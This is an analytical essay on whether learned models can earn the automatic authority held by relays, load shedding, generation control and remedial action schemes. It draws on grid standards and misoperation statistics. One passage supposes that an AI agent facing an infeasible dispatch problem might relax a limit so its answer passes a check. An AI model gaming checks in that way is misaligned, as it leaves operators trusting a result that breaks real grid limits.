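# Can machine-learning models earn the automatic authority that older power-grid controls have?

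## How power grids are controlled, and the argument about learned models

An electric power grid is a network of generators, high-voltage transmission lines, lower-voltage distribution lines and customers. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. On a transmission grid, the organisation responsible for that balance is the system operator. Its staff work in a control room, but for decades relays, generator controls and emergency schemes have opened circuit breakers and changed the output of power plants without anyone approving each action. Engineers wrote the logic of these older controls (legacy automation) rule by rule. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data or simulated experience instead, and power engineers disagree about whether such a program can earn the same authority.

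### Frequency, voltage and line loading

Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is 60 (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators' rotational energy makes up the difference, so they slow down and frequency falls across the interconnected grid. A surplus of power raises the frequency.

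Voltage is more local and depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. A generator's voltage regulator adjusts voltage by changing the current in the generator's field winding.

Two kinds of limit apply to how much power a line can carry. Current heats the line, and too much makes it sag or damages it. Long lines often also have a stability limit, above which a disturbance could pull the generators at the two ends out of step with each other.

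### Controls, from milliseconds to minutes

The protective relay is the fastest of the controls. It detects a fault, such as a short circuit, and opens circuit breakers to isolate it. Most modern relays identify a fault in about 5 milliseconds, and some newer designs in 2, according to *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021), a white paper for the US Department of Energy. The breakers then take a few cycles of the current to interrupt it. This is too fast for a person to take part. Relays work almost entirely from local measurements because a round trip to a distant control centre would add delay and another possible point of failure. The simplest kind trips when current stays above a set value for longer than a set delay. Engineers stagger the delays so that the relay nearest the fault acts first.

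Over the following seconds, governors at power plants raise the generators' output as frequency falls, in a fixed proportion that engineers call droop. With a droop of 5 per cent, a common setting, a fall of 0.06 hertz (a thousandth of the normal 60) raises output by 2 per cent of the plant's capacity. Because every participating plant follows the same kind of rule, the plants share the increase without communicating.

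Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60. That is the job of automatic generation control, which runs from the control centre. Roughly every four seconds it computes an area control error for each of the hundred or so balancing areas of North America:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is the area's share of the frequency correction, in megawatts per hertz. Suppose an area exports 100 megawatts less than planned, frequency is 0.02 hertz low and β is 1,000. The error is −120 megawatts, so the software signals selected plants to generate about 120 megawatts more. More slowly, over minutes, operators re-dispatch plants to restore reserves. They use software that solves the optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits.

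If a large loss of generation overwhelms the governors, relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages, an emergency measure called under-frequency load shedding. In North America, shedding begins before frequency falls to 59 hertz. It is meant to keep power plants connected, because a plant's own protection disconnects it when it runs too slowly, and each plant lost makes the shortage worse.

Most of the time the grid has to be run so that none of this is needed. The main rule for doing so is N-1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major element. If two identical parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts, together they may carry only 1,000, because either one must be able to take the whole flow if the other fails. The rule leaves capacity unused every hour to guard against an event that rarely happens, and it treats likely and unlikely losses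 alike.

A remedial action scheme (RAS) recovers some of that capacity. It is automatic logic that takes a pre-planned action when specified conditions occur. Dagle and Schoenwald describe the one on the Pacific AC Intertie, a group of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If a line trips while much power is flowing south, the scheme cuts hydroelectric generation in the north and switches off the California aqueduct's pumps in the south. A 1,400-megawatt resistor also switches on in the Northwest, typically for half a second, to stop generators there from speeding up too much. Engineers arm such a scheme in advance, based on studies of what each outage would require under current conditions. Dagle and Schoenwald also see this as a weakness, because the list of scenarios is very long and cannot cover every uncertainty.

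Inverters are newer to the bulk grid. These power-electronic devices connect solar plants, batteries and modern wind turbines to it, and software sets how they respond to a disturbance. They can act much faster than spinning generators. Dagle and Schoenwald want grids to use this speed, but they report significant concern about how predictable the response is and warn that badly designed inverter controls could work against one another.

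### Advice and action

An advisory tool proposes an action and leaves the decision to an operator, while a program in a closed loop acts on the grid without a person approving each action. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the system operator for most of Texas, describes advisory machine-learning software that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. A relay is the clearest example of a closed loop. The same trained model could be used in either way, but in a closed loop a wrong output could operate a circuit breaker without anyone checking it first.

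*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) takes a position in between. It sorts the use of AI in critical infrastructure by the human role: a gatekeeper whose approval the system needs, a supervisor who can interrupt it, or no human at all. It would let AI handle routine operation and "instantaneous physical stabilisation" without a human, provided the system has predefined safety constraints and a fallback. Relays and governors have always worked in roughly this way.

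Requiring a person to approve each action may also overload operators. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, consider AI agents for grid control rooms, programs that accept a goal in ordinary language and choose their own steps and tools. They argue that agents which only advise suit plans made a day ahead, but that in dispatch repeated every fifteen minutes, an operator would have to digest each cycle's output and act on it before the next arrived. Such systems have so far run in closed loop only on simulators, so this argument rests on reasoning about workload, which no trial has measured. Still, approval under that pressure could plausibly become a formality.

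Older automatic controls still depend on human approval, but it comes earlier. Engineers approve a relay's rule and settings before installation, and the rule then covers every later action. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about permits and type tests (standard laboratory tests a design must pass before installation). They say that authorisation on a grid always comes before the equipment runs. This kind of approval is worth something only if the approver can predict what the rule will do.

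### The case against closed-loop authority

The case against giving learned models this authority is mostly implicit in the tests that equipment must pass and in what protection engineers are willing to install. It can be written as the following premises and conclusion.

1. Utilities and system operators let legacy automation act without approval because it was deterministic, derived from physics, narrow in scope and exhaustively studied.
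2. These four properties justified the trust, because they let engineers know beforehand what a device would do and find the cause when it failed.
3. Learned models have none of the four.
4. Nothing else gives engineers comparable knowledge beforehand.
5. Therefore learned models should not act in closed loop on the grid, and should remain advisory tools.

Relay engineers explain the reasons behind premises 2 and 3 most fully in *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), by PSRC Working Group C43, part of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The group writes that protection engineers have preferred "transparent and relatively simple physics-based models" because protection guards lives as well as expensive equipment. When a physics-based relay fails, it fails "predictably", and engineers can work out why and correct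 it. A learned model tends to do badly on fault signatures that were not in its training data, and real faults often look different from simulated ones.

Real faults are also scarce. The group cites about 2,000 faults a year on some 620,000 kilometres of Chinese lines above 220 kilovolts, which averages one a year for a line 310 kilometres long. A model trained only on its own line's record would have almost nothing to learn from. Records from other lines may not carry over, and patterns in simulated faults may not match those in the field.

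PSRC Working Group C43 also warns that a scheme that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would still produce "dozens of daily misoperations or nonoperations" across a major grid. A misoperation means that the protection failed to act when it should have, or acted when it should not have. The number of failures depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If only faults count, a grid with 2,000 faults a year would have two failures a year. Dozens a day would require tens of thousands of decisions a day, which is reasonable only if the count includes every switching operation and harmless disturbance that a relay must ignore. Those cases do matter for a relay, so the warning holds, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions it covers.

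*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers trust a protection function because they can inspect its behaviour, repeat it and test it against explicit assumptions, and standards such as IEC 60255 specify how to do this. Machine-learning protection has no established basis for testing, auditing or certification. An earlier review of 119 studies by the same team found that only 16 per cent used real-world data.

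None of these authors draws the strict form of this conclusion. Oelhaf and colleagues are trying to build the missing basis for testing. The relay engineers object to replacing proven methods without a clear justification, but recommend learned models as a complement where physical models are imprecise or do not exist. According to their report, one such use already exists. A neural network detects whether the residual arc on a line has gone out after the relay opens one phase, which determines whether re-energising that phase will succeed.

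They also ask why a learned model would classify faults any better than the existing relay if it uses the same measured features, and why abstract features with no visible link to the physics would work better. They answer that in some cases, such as faults that draw very little current, the useful information is in high-frequency signals that cannot be interpreted with simple circuit laws. Where a conventional relay already performs well, the questions are hard to answer, and the case for taking on any new risk is weak.

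### The reply

The opposing view accepts most of premise 2 and denies premise 4.

1. What an approver needs is assurance that a program's actions will be acceptable throughout a stated range of conditions. The four criteria are one way of getting it.
2. Bounded scope limits the harm that a wrong output can do, verification supplies knowledge of behaviour in advance, and staged deployment adds evidence from the real grid.
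3. For some functions these measures together can give assurance as good as that behind legacy automation.
4. Therefore learned models can earn closed-loop authority, one function at a time.

In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) concede to the other side that a test score is purely statistical and doesn't indicate what a model will do at untested points. They also accept that a model with excellent scores can perform very poorly when conditions differ from those of its training, which engineers call distribution shift. For safety-critical uses, they therefore argue for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the trained model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. They expect trust to come as people test models and the models prove reliable over time.

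*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues for bounded scope, and for building in monitoring and fallback from the start, as existing grid protection does. It still keeps the old standard that faster control needs a decision regime that is "deterministic, certifiable, and constraint-preserving by construction". It argues, against the sceptics, that builders of AI systems can and should meet that standard.

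The best source on staged deployment is again the relay engineers' PSRC Working Group C43. It would let a new scheme run first in monitoring mode, also called shadow mode, on live data with no power to act. Installation would begin at non-critical points, with continued comparison against a conventional method and a backup in case the model fails. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes the same path for the energy industry, with people in the loop at the start and a gradual release as confidence grows.

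Confidence in a model has to cover rare conditions as well as normal ones. Zhang and colleagues write of agents that "Autonomy is earned under normal conditions but must be redeemed under rare ones". This problem seems to affect models with fixed weights more than they allow. They say such a model largely escapes it because the thing under test stays the same. But at the fault rate in the Chinese figures, a 100-kilometre line has one fault in about three years, so a model in shadow mode there for a year would most likely meet none. It could behave well for thousands of hours without producing any evidence of how it handles a fault, which is its purpose. Zhang and colleagues propose that agents be given more autonomy on the basis of evidence from rare conditions, not accumulated running hours, and the same rule suits fixed models. In practice, much of that evidence has to come from simulation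 or proof.

### The four criteria as tests

Premise 3 is hard to assess while the criteria remain adjectives. Each can become something an engineer could check.

To check that a control is **deterministic**, testers replay the same recorded measurements from the same starting state, many times and on several units of the same version. The outputs and their timing must agree within a stated tolerance.

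**Every setting must be derived from physics.** An engineer must be able to name the physical law or grid study a setting comes from and recalculate it when the grid changes. Distance relays meet this requirement easily. A distance relay divides voltage by current to get impedance, which grows with the distance to the fault, and engineers typically set its fastest zone to about 80 per cent of the line's impedance. If the line is rebuilt, they can calculate the new setting from the new impedance. Nobody can do this for the individual weights in a neural network. The distinction is not absolute, however. PSRC Working Group C43 points out that practically every relay is already a classifier, which compares a measured feature with a threshold to separate "fault" from "no fault", and that the thresholds come partly from experience.

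A control is **narrow in scope** if engineers can list, before installation, every input, every possible output and the worst effect that any output could have on the grid, and if that list is still complete when the program runs. Many learned models can meet this condition. A network whose only output is "fault" or "no fault" is as narrow as a relay, and a control policy trained by trial and error in simulation has a fixed set of actions. The agents that Zhang and colleagues describe don't meet it, because they choose their information and tools as they go. If a dispatch problem had no feasible solution, such an agent might relax one of the limits to get an answer. The answer would then pass a check against the limits, because the check would use the relaxed limit.

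To count as **exhaustively studied**, a model needs a stated range of operating conditions and tests, simulations or a proof that cover all of it. Testing every combination of inputs is impractical. Stiasny and colleagues calculate that a model with 10 inputs, each divided into only 10 levels, has 10 billion combinations, which would take over 300 years to simulate at one per second. Conventional relays also have many possible conditions, yet by the working group's account their testing involves thousands of cases, not billions. This is defensible because relays have a simple structure, so each test covers a whole region of inputs. If an overcurrent relay trips at 1,000 amperes, for example, nobody needs to test it at 1,500. A test of a neural network covers only the point tested, unless someone proves that the result holds more widely. Such proofs can be a large task. *GPU-Accelerated Verification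 of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) says that a grid application may have hundreds or thousands of safety metrics to check, such as the flow on every individual line.

### Repeatable and predictable

Much of the disagreement about determinism comes from using the word for two properties. A program is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output, and predictable if an engineer can say what it will do without running it.

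A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input on the same hardware and software. In the common design that Stiasny and colleagues use, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds other fixed numbers and replaces any negative result with zero. None of these steps is random, so the claim that learned models are not deterministic is false for this kind of network. Zhang and colleagues class frozen models with ordinary equipment, as objects that engineers can review, seal and "exhaustively" test before deployment. It seems right that engineers can review and seal these models, but the 10 billion combinations are an obstacle to testing them exhaustively.

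An engineer can tell in advance what an overcurrent relay will do at any current, but the only general way to find out what the network will do with an input is to run it. Each unit that replaces negatives with zero is either on or off for a given input, and each pattern of on and off units gives the network a different formula. Fifty such units have up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a million billion, though many may never occur. A small change in the input may switch the network to a different formula.

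Repeatability is also easy to lose. The relay engineers describe models that keep learning from live data after installation. Such a model's response to a given fault may change from one month to the next, because it is no longer the same model that was tested last year. An agent with a memory has the same problem.

An approver may not need to predict exactly what a learned model will do. Suppose the model can only adjust a battery's output, by at most 20 megawatts, and studies show that the grid tolerates any adjustment of that size. An engineer can then conclude that the model's choice won't cause a violation, without knowing what it will be. Approval is harder when no such harmless range exists. For example, when a line faults, a relay can either trip or not trip, and one of those actions is wrong.

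## What the historical record shows about the four criteria

The first premise of the case against learned models is that older controls earned their authority by meeting the four criteria. Distance relays, under-frequency load shedding, automatic generation control and remedial action schemes are a fair test of this historical claim, because they differ widely in speed, complexity and the damage a wrong action can do.

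### How each control decides

A distance relay measures impedance (voltage divided by current), and its response depends on the zone in which the measurement falls. With illustrative settings for a 20-ohm line, the relay trips at once below 16 ohms (80 per cent of the line), after about 0.3 seconds between 16 and 24 ohms, and after about a second between 24 and 60 ohms. A fault at 18 ohms is on the line, but measurement error makes it hard to distinguish from one just past the far end, so the relay waits long enough for the next line's relay to clear any fault on that line. The 60-ohm zone is a backup in case the next line's protection fails.

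Heavy load can bring the ratio of voltage to current inside the backup zone even when there is no fault. A line carrying 2,100 amperes at 118 kilovolts per phase, for example, has a ratio of about 56 ohms. Many relays also use the angle between voltage and current to separate load from faults, but low voltage and high current shrink the margin between the two. Relays tripped heavily loaded lines in this way during the 2003 North American blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory grid standards, now has a standard on how much load a relay must allow without tripping. Guidance on applying the standard's main requirement was still pending in February 2026, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Hargrave, 2026).

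Under-frequency load shedding needs only one measurement. If generation suddenly falls short by a fraction ΔP of the running generators' capacity, frequency on a 60-hertz grid starts to fall at

rate of fall = 60 × ΔP / (2H) hertz per second

Here H is the energy stored in the rotating machines divided by their capacity, typically a few seconds. With H at 4 seconds and a shortage of 10 per cent, frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second. Suppose relays disconnect customers equal to 5 per cent of capacity at 59.5 hertz and another 5 per cent at 59.3. Frequency reaches 59.5 hertz after about 0.7 seconds, and the first disconnection halves the shortage. Frequency then falls half as fast and reaches 59.3 hertz about 0.5 seconds later, when the second disconnection removes the rest of the shortage. Governors and relay delays would change these times somewhat, and the real steps vary between interconnections.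 The same reasoning applies whatever caused the shortage.

For automatic generation control, NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015) writes the area control error (ACE) in a slightly different form from the earlier one. Apart from small corrections for meter and clock errors, it is

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

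Interchange is the area's net export of power. B, the frequency bias setting, is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, so the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz, and −10B is the earlier β. Suppose exports are 30 megawatts short, B is −50 and frequency is 0.02 hertz low. Then

ACE = −30 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = −30 − 10 = −40 megawatts

and the software raises the area's generation by about 40 megawatts.

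The frequency term also stops the software from undoing the governors' work. If a plant trips in a neighbouring area and frequency falls by the same 0.02 hertz, this area's governors might push its exports 10 megawatts above schedule. The two terms are then +10 and −10, the ACE is zero, and the extra 10 megawatts keep flowing to the neighbour. This works only if B matches the area's actual response. If the governors add 15 megawatts instead, the ACE is +5 and the software starts to cut generation that the neighbour still needs.

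A remedial action scheme (RAS), unlike load shedding, depends on which outage has occurred. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard that engineers know as PRC-012-2, has an example in which two lines connect a group of generators to its customers and neither line can carry the full output alone. Suppose each line can carry 500 megawatts and output can reach 900. Offline studies might then produce this arming table:

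| Combined flow before the outage | Armed? | Action if either line trips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 MW | No | None |
| 501 to 700 MW | Yes | Disconnect 200 MW of generation |
| 701 to 900 MW | Yes | Disconnect 400 MW of generation |

Each row leaves at most 500 megawatts on the surviving line. The table is valid only for the grid the engineers studied. In NERC's example, a new group of customers later connects partway along one of the lines. The scheme must then monitor three line sections, which requires new inputs and new logic.

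### The scores

The table applies the tests set out earlier for each criterion.

| Control | Deterministic | Derived from physics | Narrow in scope | Exhaustively studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance relay | Yes | Mostly. Reach follows from line impedance; margins and delays draw on experience | Mostly. Few inputs and one output, but tripping on heavy load can spread an outage | The device, largely. Its effect on a stressed grid, no |
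| Under-frequency load shedding | Yes | Partly. Frequency measures the shortage; the steps are a compromise | Yes | Partly, and mainly in simulation |
| Automatic generation control | Yes | Partly. The formula is physical; engineers have estimated B from past events | Partly. Operators add other objectives | No. The main check is performance in service |
| Remedial action scheme | Yes, once armed | Partly. The actions come from simulations of the grid | Partly. Actions are listed, but schemes can interact | Partly. Studies cannot cover every condition |

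Determinism is the only criterion with a yes in every row. The distance relay comes closest to matching the description in the first premise, and automatic generation control matches it least.

The bias setting B is a particular problem for the claim that these controls came from physics. *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, a rule from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards for the United States, quotes a definition under which B may be fixed or variable. A marked-up standard from NERC (2013) includes one older way of choosing a fixed value, which was to average the area's observed response in several disturbances during on-peak hours, and this amounts to fitting a parameter to data. A sceptic can fairly reply that B is a single number whose effect anyone can trace through the formula, while nobody can do this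 with the weights of a neural network. But that is an objection to having too many fitted numbers to follow, and a control can pass that test without having every setting derived from physics.

Automatic generation control is also less narrow than its formula suggests. According to NERC's *Frequency Response and Bias* (2008), many areas added other objectives to the basic control, such as offsetting past deviations from scheduled interchange. NERC accepted this as long as the basic control mode stayed in place.

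Exhaustive study is the criterion that the historical record supports least. Nobody can create a large shortage on a live interconnection to test load shedding, so the evidence that it works comes from simulations and rare emergencies. For a RAS, Dagle and Schoenwald suggest research into a different design, which would act in proportion to the measured phase angle between the two ends of a transmission path. This angle widens as the path comes under stress. They argue that the design would remove or greatly simplify the logic that links each outage to an action, and that its response would be appropriate whatever events had led to the stress. Load shedding already has this property. An engineer may have more confidence in a simple rule that holds regardless of cause than in a long list of studied cases.

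### What "studied" meant in practice

Relays are formally evaluated through type tests. According to Oelhaf and colleagues, testers usually use dedicated equipment to evaluate a relay against IEC 60255 or similar requirements, and third parties assess whether it conforms. One part of that standard, IEC 60255-121, treats the point in the voltage cycle at which a fault begins as a controlled test parameter. This point matters because it affects how lopsided the fault current is, and a lopsided current can distort the relay's estimate of the distance to the fault.

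A type test cannot show that an engineer has chosen the right reach for a particular line or wired the relay correctly. That depends on setting calculations, commissioning tests at the site and later maintenance. The rules for these stages have been slower to settle. In *Protection System Maintenance Reliability Standard*, FERC approved a revised maintenance standard to replace four older ones and told NERC to report on the development of guidance for commissioning protection systems. More recently, a proposed revision was meant to clarify that the maintenance standard covers protective functions inside voltage regulators and other control systems. The first draft won only 35 per cent support, Hargrave reports, and the project had made no further progress by February 2026.

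PRC-012-2 is about the effect of a scheme on the whole grid. Before a new or functionally modified RAS enters service, its owner must send the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review them unless the parties agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem it identifies. Further checks follow once the scheme is running:

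- At least every five full calendar years, the planning coordinator (the body that studies the area's future grid) evaluates whether the scheme still solves its problem and avoids harmful interactions with other controls.
- Within 120 days of an operation, or of a failure to operate when expected, the owner helps to analyse whether the scheme acted under the right conditions, responded as designed and had any adverse effect. The parties can agree on a different deadline.
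- At least every six full calendar years, the owner helps to carry out a functional test. For schemes with "limited impact", meaning that neither a wrong action nor a missed one could contribute to a cascading failure or similar instability, the interval is twelve.

Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) lists the standard as effective from 1 January 2021, with no successor as of August 2026. The first evaluations of existing schemes were due by 1 January 2026, and the first functional tests of schemes without the limited-impact label are due by 1 January 2027. Regional bodies also have their own guidance. WECC's *RAS Design Guide* (2021), for the western interconnection, covers arming, redundancy and test procedures. Members of the north-eastern body NPCC approved revised criteria in October 2025, according to IESO's *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025).

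Much of the assurance in PRC-012-2 comes from assuming that the scheme will fail. Unless a scheme has limited impact, its owner must show that if a single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid stays stable, no cascade follows and equipment stays within its ratings. The grid must also meet its performance requirements when the scheme is needed, even if one of the scheme's components has failed. This reasoning is close to the argument from bounded scope.

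However, the single-component rule does not cover a learned model's most likely error, a wrong output from equipment that is working normally. Duplicate hardware would not help if both copies ran the same model. The limited-impact test fits better because it depends on what a wrong action would do to the grid, whatever caused the error.

NERC also distinguishes between changing a number and changing the logic. If studies show that a scheme should arm at 450 megawatts instead of 500, with no other change, the owner does not need a new review. The owner also does not need a review to replace an old relay with a microprocessor relay that performs only the same functions, but does need one if the new relay adds logic. Retraining a neural network changes only numbers, yet it can change the response to any input, so it seems closer to a change of logic.

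Studies also depend on the accuracy of the grid model they use. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes a European incident in which a device joining two parts of a substation opened. Power shifted onto other lines and overloaded them, and within 20 seconds the grid had split in two. Engineers knew that the device could open, but their study model did not represent it, so they had neglected the case. Differences between planning and real-time models also came up in the analysis of the 2011 Arizona-Southern California outage.

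### The explanation from speed

A rival account is that these controls received authority because no person could act in time, and the tests and reviews came afterwards. Dagle and Schoenwald write that protection has to be fast "out of necessity", because a short circuit destroys equipment if it persists. Utilities were using distance relays in the 1920s, long before the current IEC requirements for them existed. Manufacturers and utilities tested relays in those years too, but relays first received their authority without common standards or independent certificates.

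The sooner a fault clears, the less it disturbs the generators and the more power a stability-limited line can safely carry. According to Dagle and Schoenwald, breakers that could clear a fault within a few cycles made extra-high-voltage transmission possible in the mid-twentieth century, and the hope of higher ratings gave engineers another reason to make protection even faster.

Load shedding also fits the explanation based on speed. In the example above, an operator would have about 1.2 seconds to notice the shortage, decide how many customers to disconnect and carry out two rounds of disconnections. Automatic load shedding requires a lot of authority. Some NERC rules apply to systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more "without human operator initiation".

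Speed cannot be the reason automatic generation control acts without approval. The control updates about every four seconds and changes plants' output over minutes, and operators once did the same job by telephone and manual adjustment. Losing it is not an immediate emergency either. Dagle and Schoenwald write that if communications failed completely, plants would hold their last assigned output and governors would keep the grid stable, although the risk would grow over time.

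A better explanation is that its mistakes are usually small, visible and reversible. A wrong signal moves some plants in the wrong direction, but the next calculation can correct it and operators can take over. The main formal check on it is also based on results. Under BAL-001-2, which Certrec (2025) lists as mandatory, NERC scores each area on how well it balances supply and demand over time. Unlike a relay, which rarely meets a fault, this control acts every few seconds and the results show up in frequency and interchange, so normal operation provides useful evidence of how well it works.

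Remedial action schemes need to be fast because of an earlier choice to run lines heavily loaded. Once such a line has tripped, only automatic action is fast enough, but the system operator could have kept the flow lower beforehand. NERC acknowledges that owners may install a scheme for an economic or operational advantage.

The record for these schemes also shows that enforceable assurance can come late, even as the schemes keep operating. NERC's board adopted the first version of the review standard in 2005. In 2007 FERC labelled it "fill-in-the-blank" and took no action on it. A related standard called for assessing the schemes at least every five years, but FERC later recalled that NERC had not submitted the regional procedures for doing so. Henneberg and Erwin report in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC also objected that the drafts gave duties to the wrong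 regional bodies. FERC approved PRC-012-2 only in 2017, and it took effect more than three years later. Records of British Columbia's regulator, BCUC, show that some of the standard's requirements were in abeyance in the province before a 2025 assessment.

The delay affected only independent, enforceable review across the whole of the United States. Engineers cannot build an arming table without studies, the western and north-eastern regions had their own review processes before PRC-012-2, and Henneberg and Erwin note that FERC approved three companion standards for scheme owners.

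Speed also explains only part of the history. It explains why some automatic device had to act, but not why one device would be preferable to another, since a relay that tripped at random would be just as fast.

### Conditions of trust and later additions

Grid controls were deterministic and narrow in scope from the start, though early engineers had little choice. An electromechanical relay built from magnets and springs could respond to only a few quantities, in a fixed way. The move to digital equipment is better evidence of what engineers preferred, because it allowed far more complicated logic. Dagle and Schoenwald report that the first digital controls in substations and power plants copied the behaviour of the analogue devices they replaced, and that features such as fault location and remote setting changes came later. This is some evidence that engineers valued predictable behaviour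 for its own sake, but they could also have copied the old devices so that utilities could keep their existing settings and procedures.

Distance relays had to be derived from physics, because they could not work without a known line impedance. Not every control had to meet this criterion, since automatic generation control has run with a bias setting averaged from past disturbances. Load shedding and remedial action schemes plainly needed some study beforehand, but the studies were never exhaustive, and failures exposed the gaps. Load-shedding programmes spread after the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, and the rules on relay loading followed the 2003 blackout.

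The first premise therefore overstates the historical record. Predictable behaviour is the most plausible condition of trust in all four controls, but much of the formal assurance came after they had authority. Learned models may not be able to gain authority in that order. Early relays did a job that no person could do, whereas a learned model would usually replace or supplement a control that already works, so a utility loses little by waiting for evidence. Control rooms already treat new software this way. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that a new tool can take many years to reach operators, with extensive testing first, and that operators also expect to be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. Operators can take over from a generation control that updates every four seconds, but a relay opens the breaker before anyone can intervene.

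## Misoperation statistics and blackout investigations

A relay acts before anyone can intervene, so its mistakes affect the grid immediately. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 1,085 misoperations of protection systems in North America in 2024, about three a day, most of which did little harm. But relays and automatic schemes that worked exactly as they were set to also helped spread two of the continent's best-documented blackouts, in 2003 and 2011.

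### What the misoperation rate measures

After a protection system opens a breaker, its owner has to work out whether it should have done so. NERC's standard PRC-004 allows 120 days for this. Trips that come too late also count as misoperations. Owners report their misoperations, and the total number of operations, to a shared database. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from one of NERC's six regional bodies, gives the formula for the rate:

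misoperation rate = misoperations ÷ total protection system operations

NERC's counts for the whole continent give these rates:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC finds the 2024 fall in the misoperation rate statistically significant, but misoperations fell by 3 per cent from 2023 while operations rose by 8 per cent. If operations had stayed at the 2023 level, the rate would have been 6.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the increase in operations. Half of the extra operations were in the south-eastern region, which Hurricane Helene hit that year. Storms cause faults that relays clear correctly, so a stormy year can lower the misoperation rate even if protection has not improved.

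In the north-east, by contrast, the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 per cent. NERC attributes this partly to fewer operations, which may reflect better weather or tree trimming. Misoperations also increased, partly because of flooding and a change in how one company decided what to report. The rate depends on owners' judgements about their own equipment, which can change.

The American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's 2026 edition gives no misoperation rate, but some regional figures for 2025 exist. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) shows an increase from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. In the upper Midwest, the rate was close to 6 per cent in 2024, the lowest in six years, and Bernhagen expected a similar figure for 2025 (*Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*). These regions do not establish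 a continental trend, but the Texas increase is a reason not to assume that the 2024 improvement continued.

The denominator of the misoperation rate counts only operations, and leaves out all the occasions on which a relay correctly did nothing. A rate of 5.6 per cent therefore does not mean that a relay has a 5.6 per cent chance of failing. Suppose a relay meets 10 faults on its own line and 10,000 disturbances that it should ignore. It trips for all 10 faults and once needlessly. Its misoperation rate is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, although it responded wrongly only once in 10,010 events.

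The rate also doesn't measure the yearly risk for a piece of equipment. NERC counts 30,014 transmission circuits above 100 kilovolts. If every misoperation had happened on these circuits, each would have had one about every 28 years on average. The real interval per circuit is longer because some misoperations involve transformers and generators, and the interval per relay is longer still because most circuits have several relays.

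For the same reason, the misoperation rate is not directly comparable with a neural network's test accuracy. A network that classifies 98 per cent of test cases correctly could be far worse than relays with a 5.6 per cent misoperation rate if the 2 per cent it gets wrong includes ordinary disturbances that happen all day. A fair comparison would run the network in shadow mode beside the existing relay and count the errors of both over the same events, including those that call for no action.

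PSRC Working Group C43 warns of dozens of errors a day from a scheme that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Existing protection makes about three a day across the continent. If the group's estimate is right, a learned scheme with that success rate would make roughly ten times as many errors as the equipment it replaced.

### Needless trips and failures to trip

Protection engineers divide reliability into dependability, which means tripping when there is a fault to clear, and security, which means not tripping otherwise. Settings that improve one usually weaken the other. For example, a relay with a longer backup zone catches more faults that another relay has missed, but is also more likely to trip on heavy load.

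The misoperation rate gives failures to trip and needless trips equal weight. In the western interconnection, WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations for the fourth quarter of 2025, or 4.3 per cent. Six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, about one for every 200 operations. WECC considers these more severe than needless trips because the fault stays on the grid longer and protection elsewhere has to clear it. That usually means disconnecting more equipment. Six was more than in a typical quarter, and WECC plans to investigate, but its misoperation indicator still showed green because the overall rate was low.

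Needless trips are by far the most common kind of misoperation, according to *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study with a 2021 report number. A grid that satisfies N-1 can lose one line to a needless trip and stay within its limits. A needless trip is more dangerous when the grid is already under stress or when it coincides with a real fault. In 2024, 34 of the 60 transmission-related events serious enough for NERC's event analysis involved a misoperation, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. These figures show that protection often makes a serious disturbance worse, or at least fails to contain it as designed. They do not show that misoperations caused the events, and the criteria for inclusion favour cases in which several pieces of equipment tripped unexpectedly.

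### Wrong settings in working relays

NERC traces 43 per cent of the 2024 misoperations to human performance:

- Incorrect settings caused 26 per cent. An engineer had issued a wrong value, such as a reach that was too long.
- In another 9 per cent, technicians had left equipment in the wrong state after working on it, for example with a test switch open.
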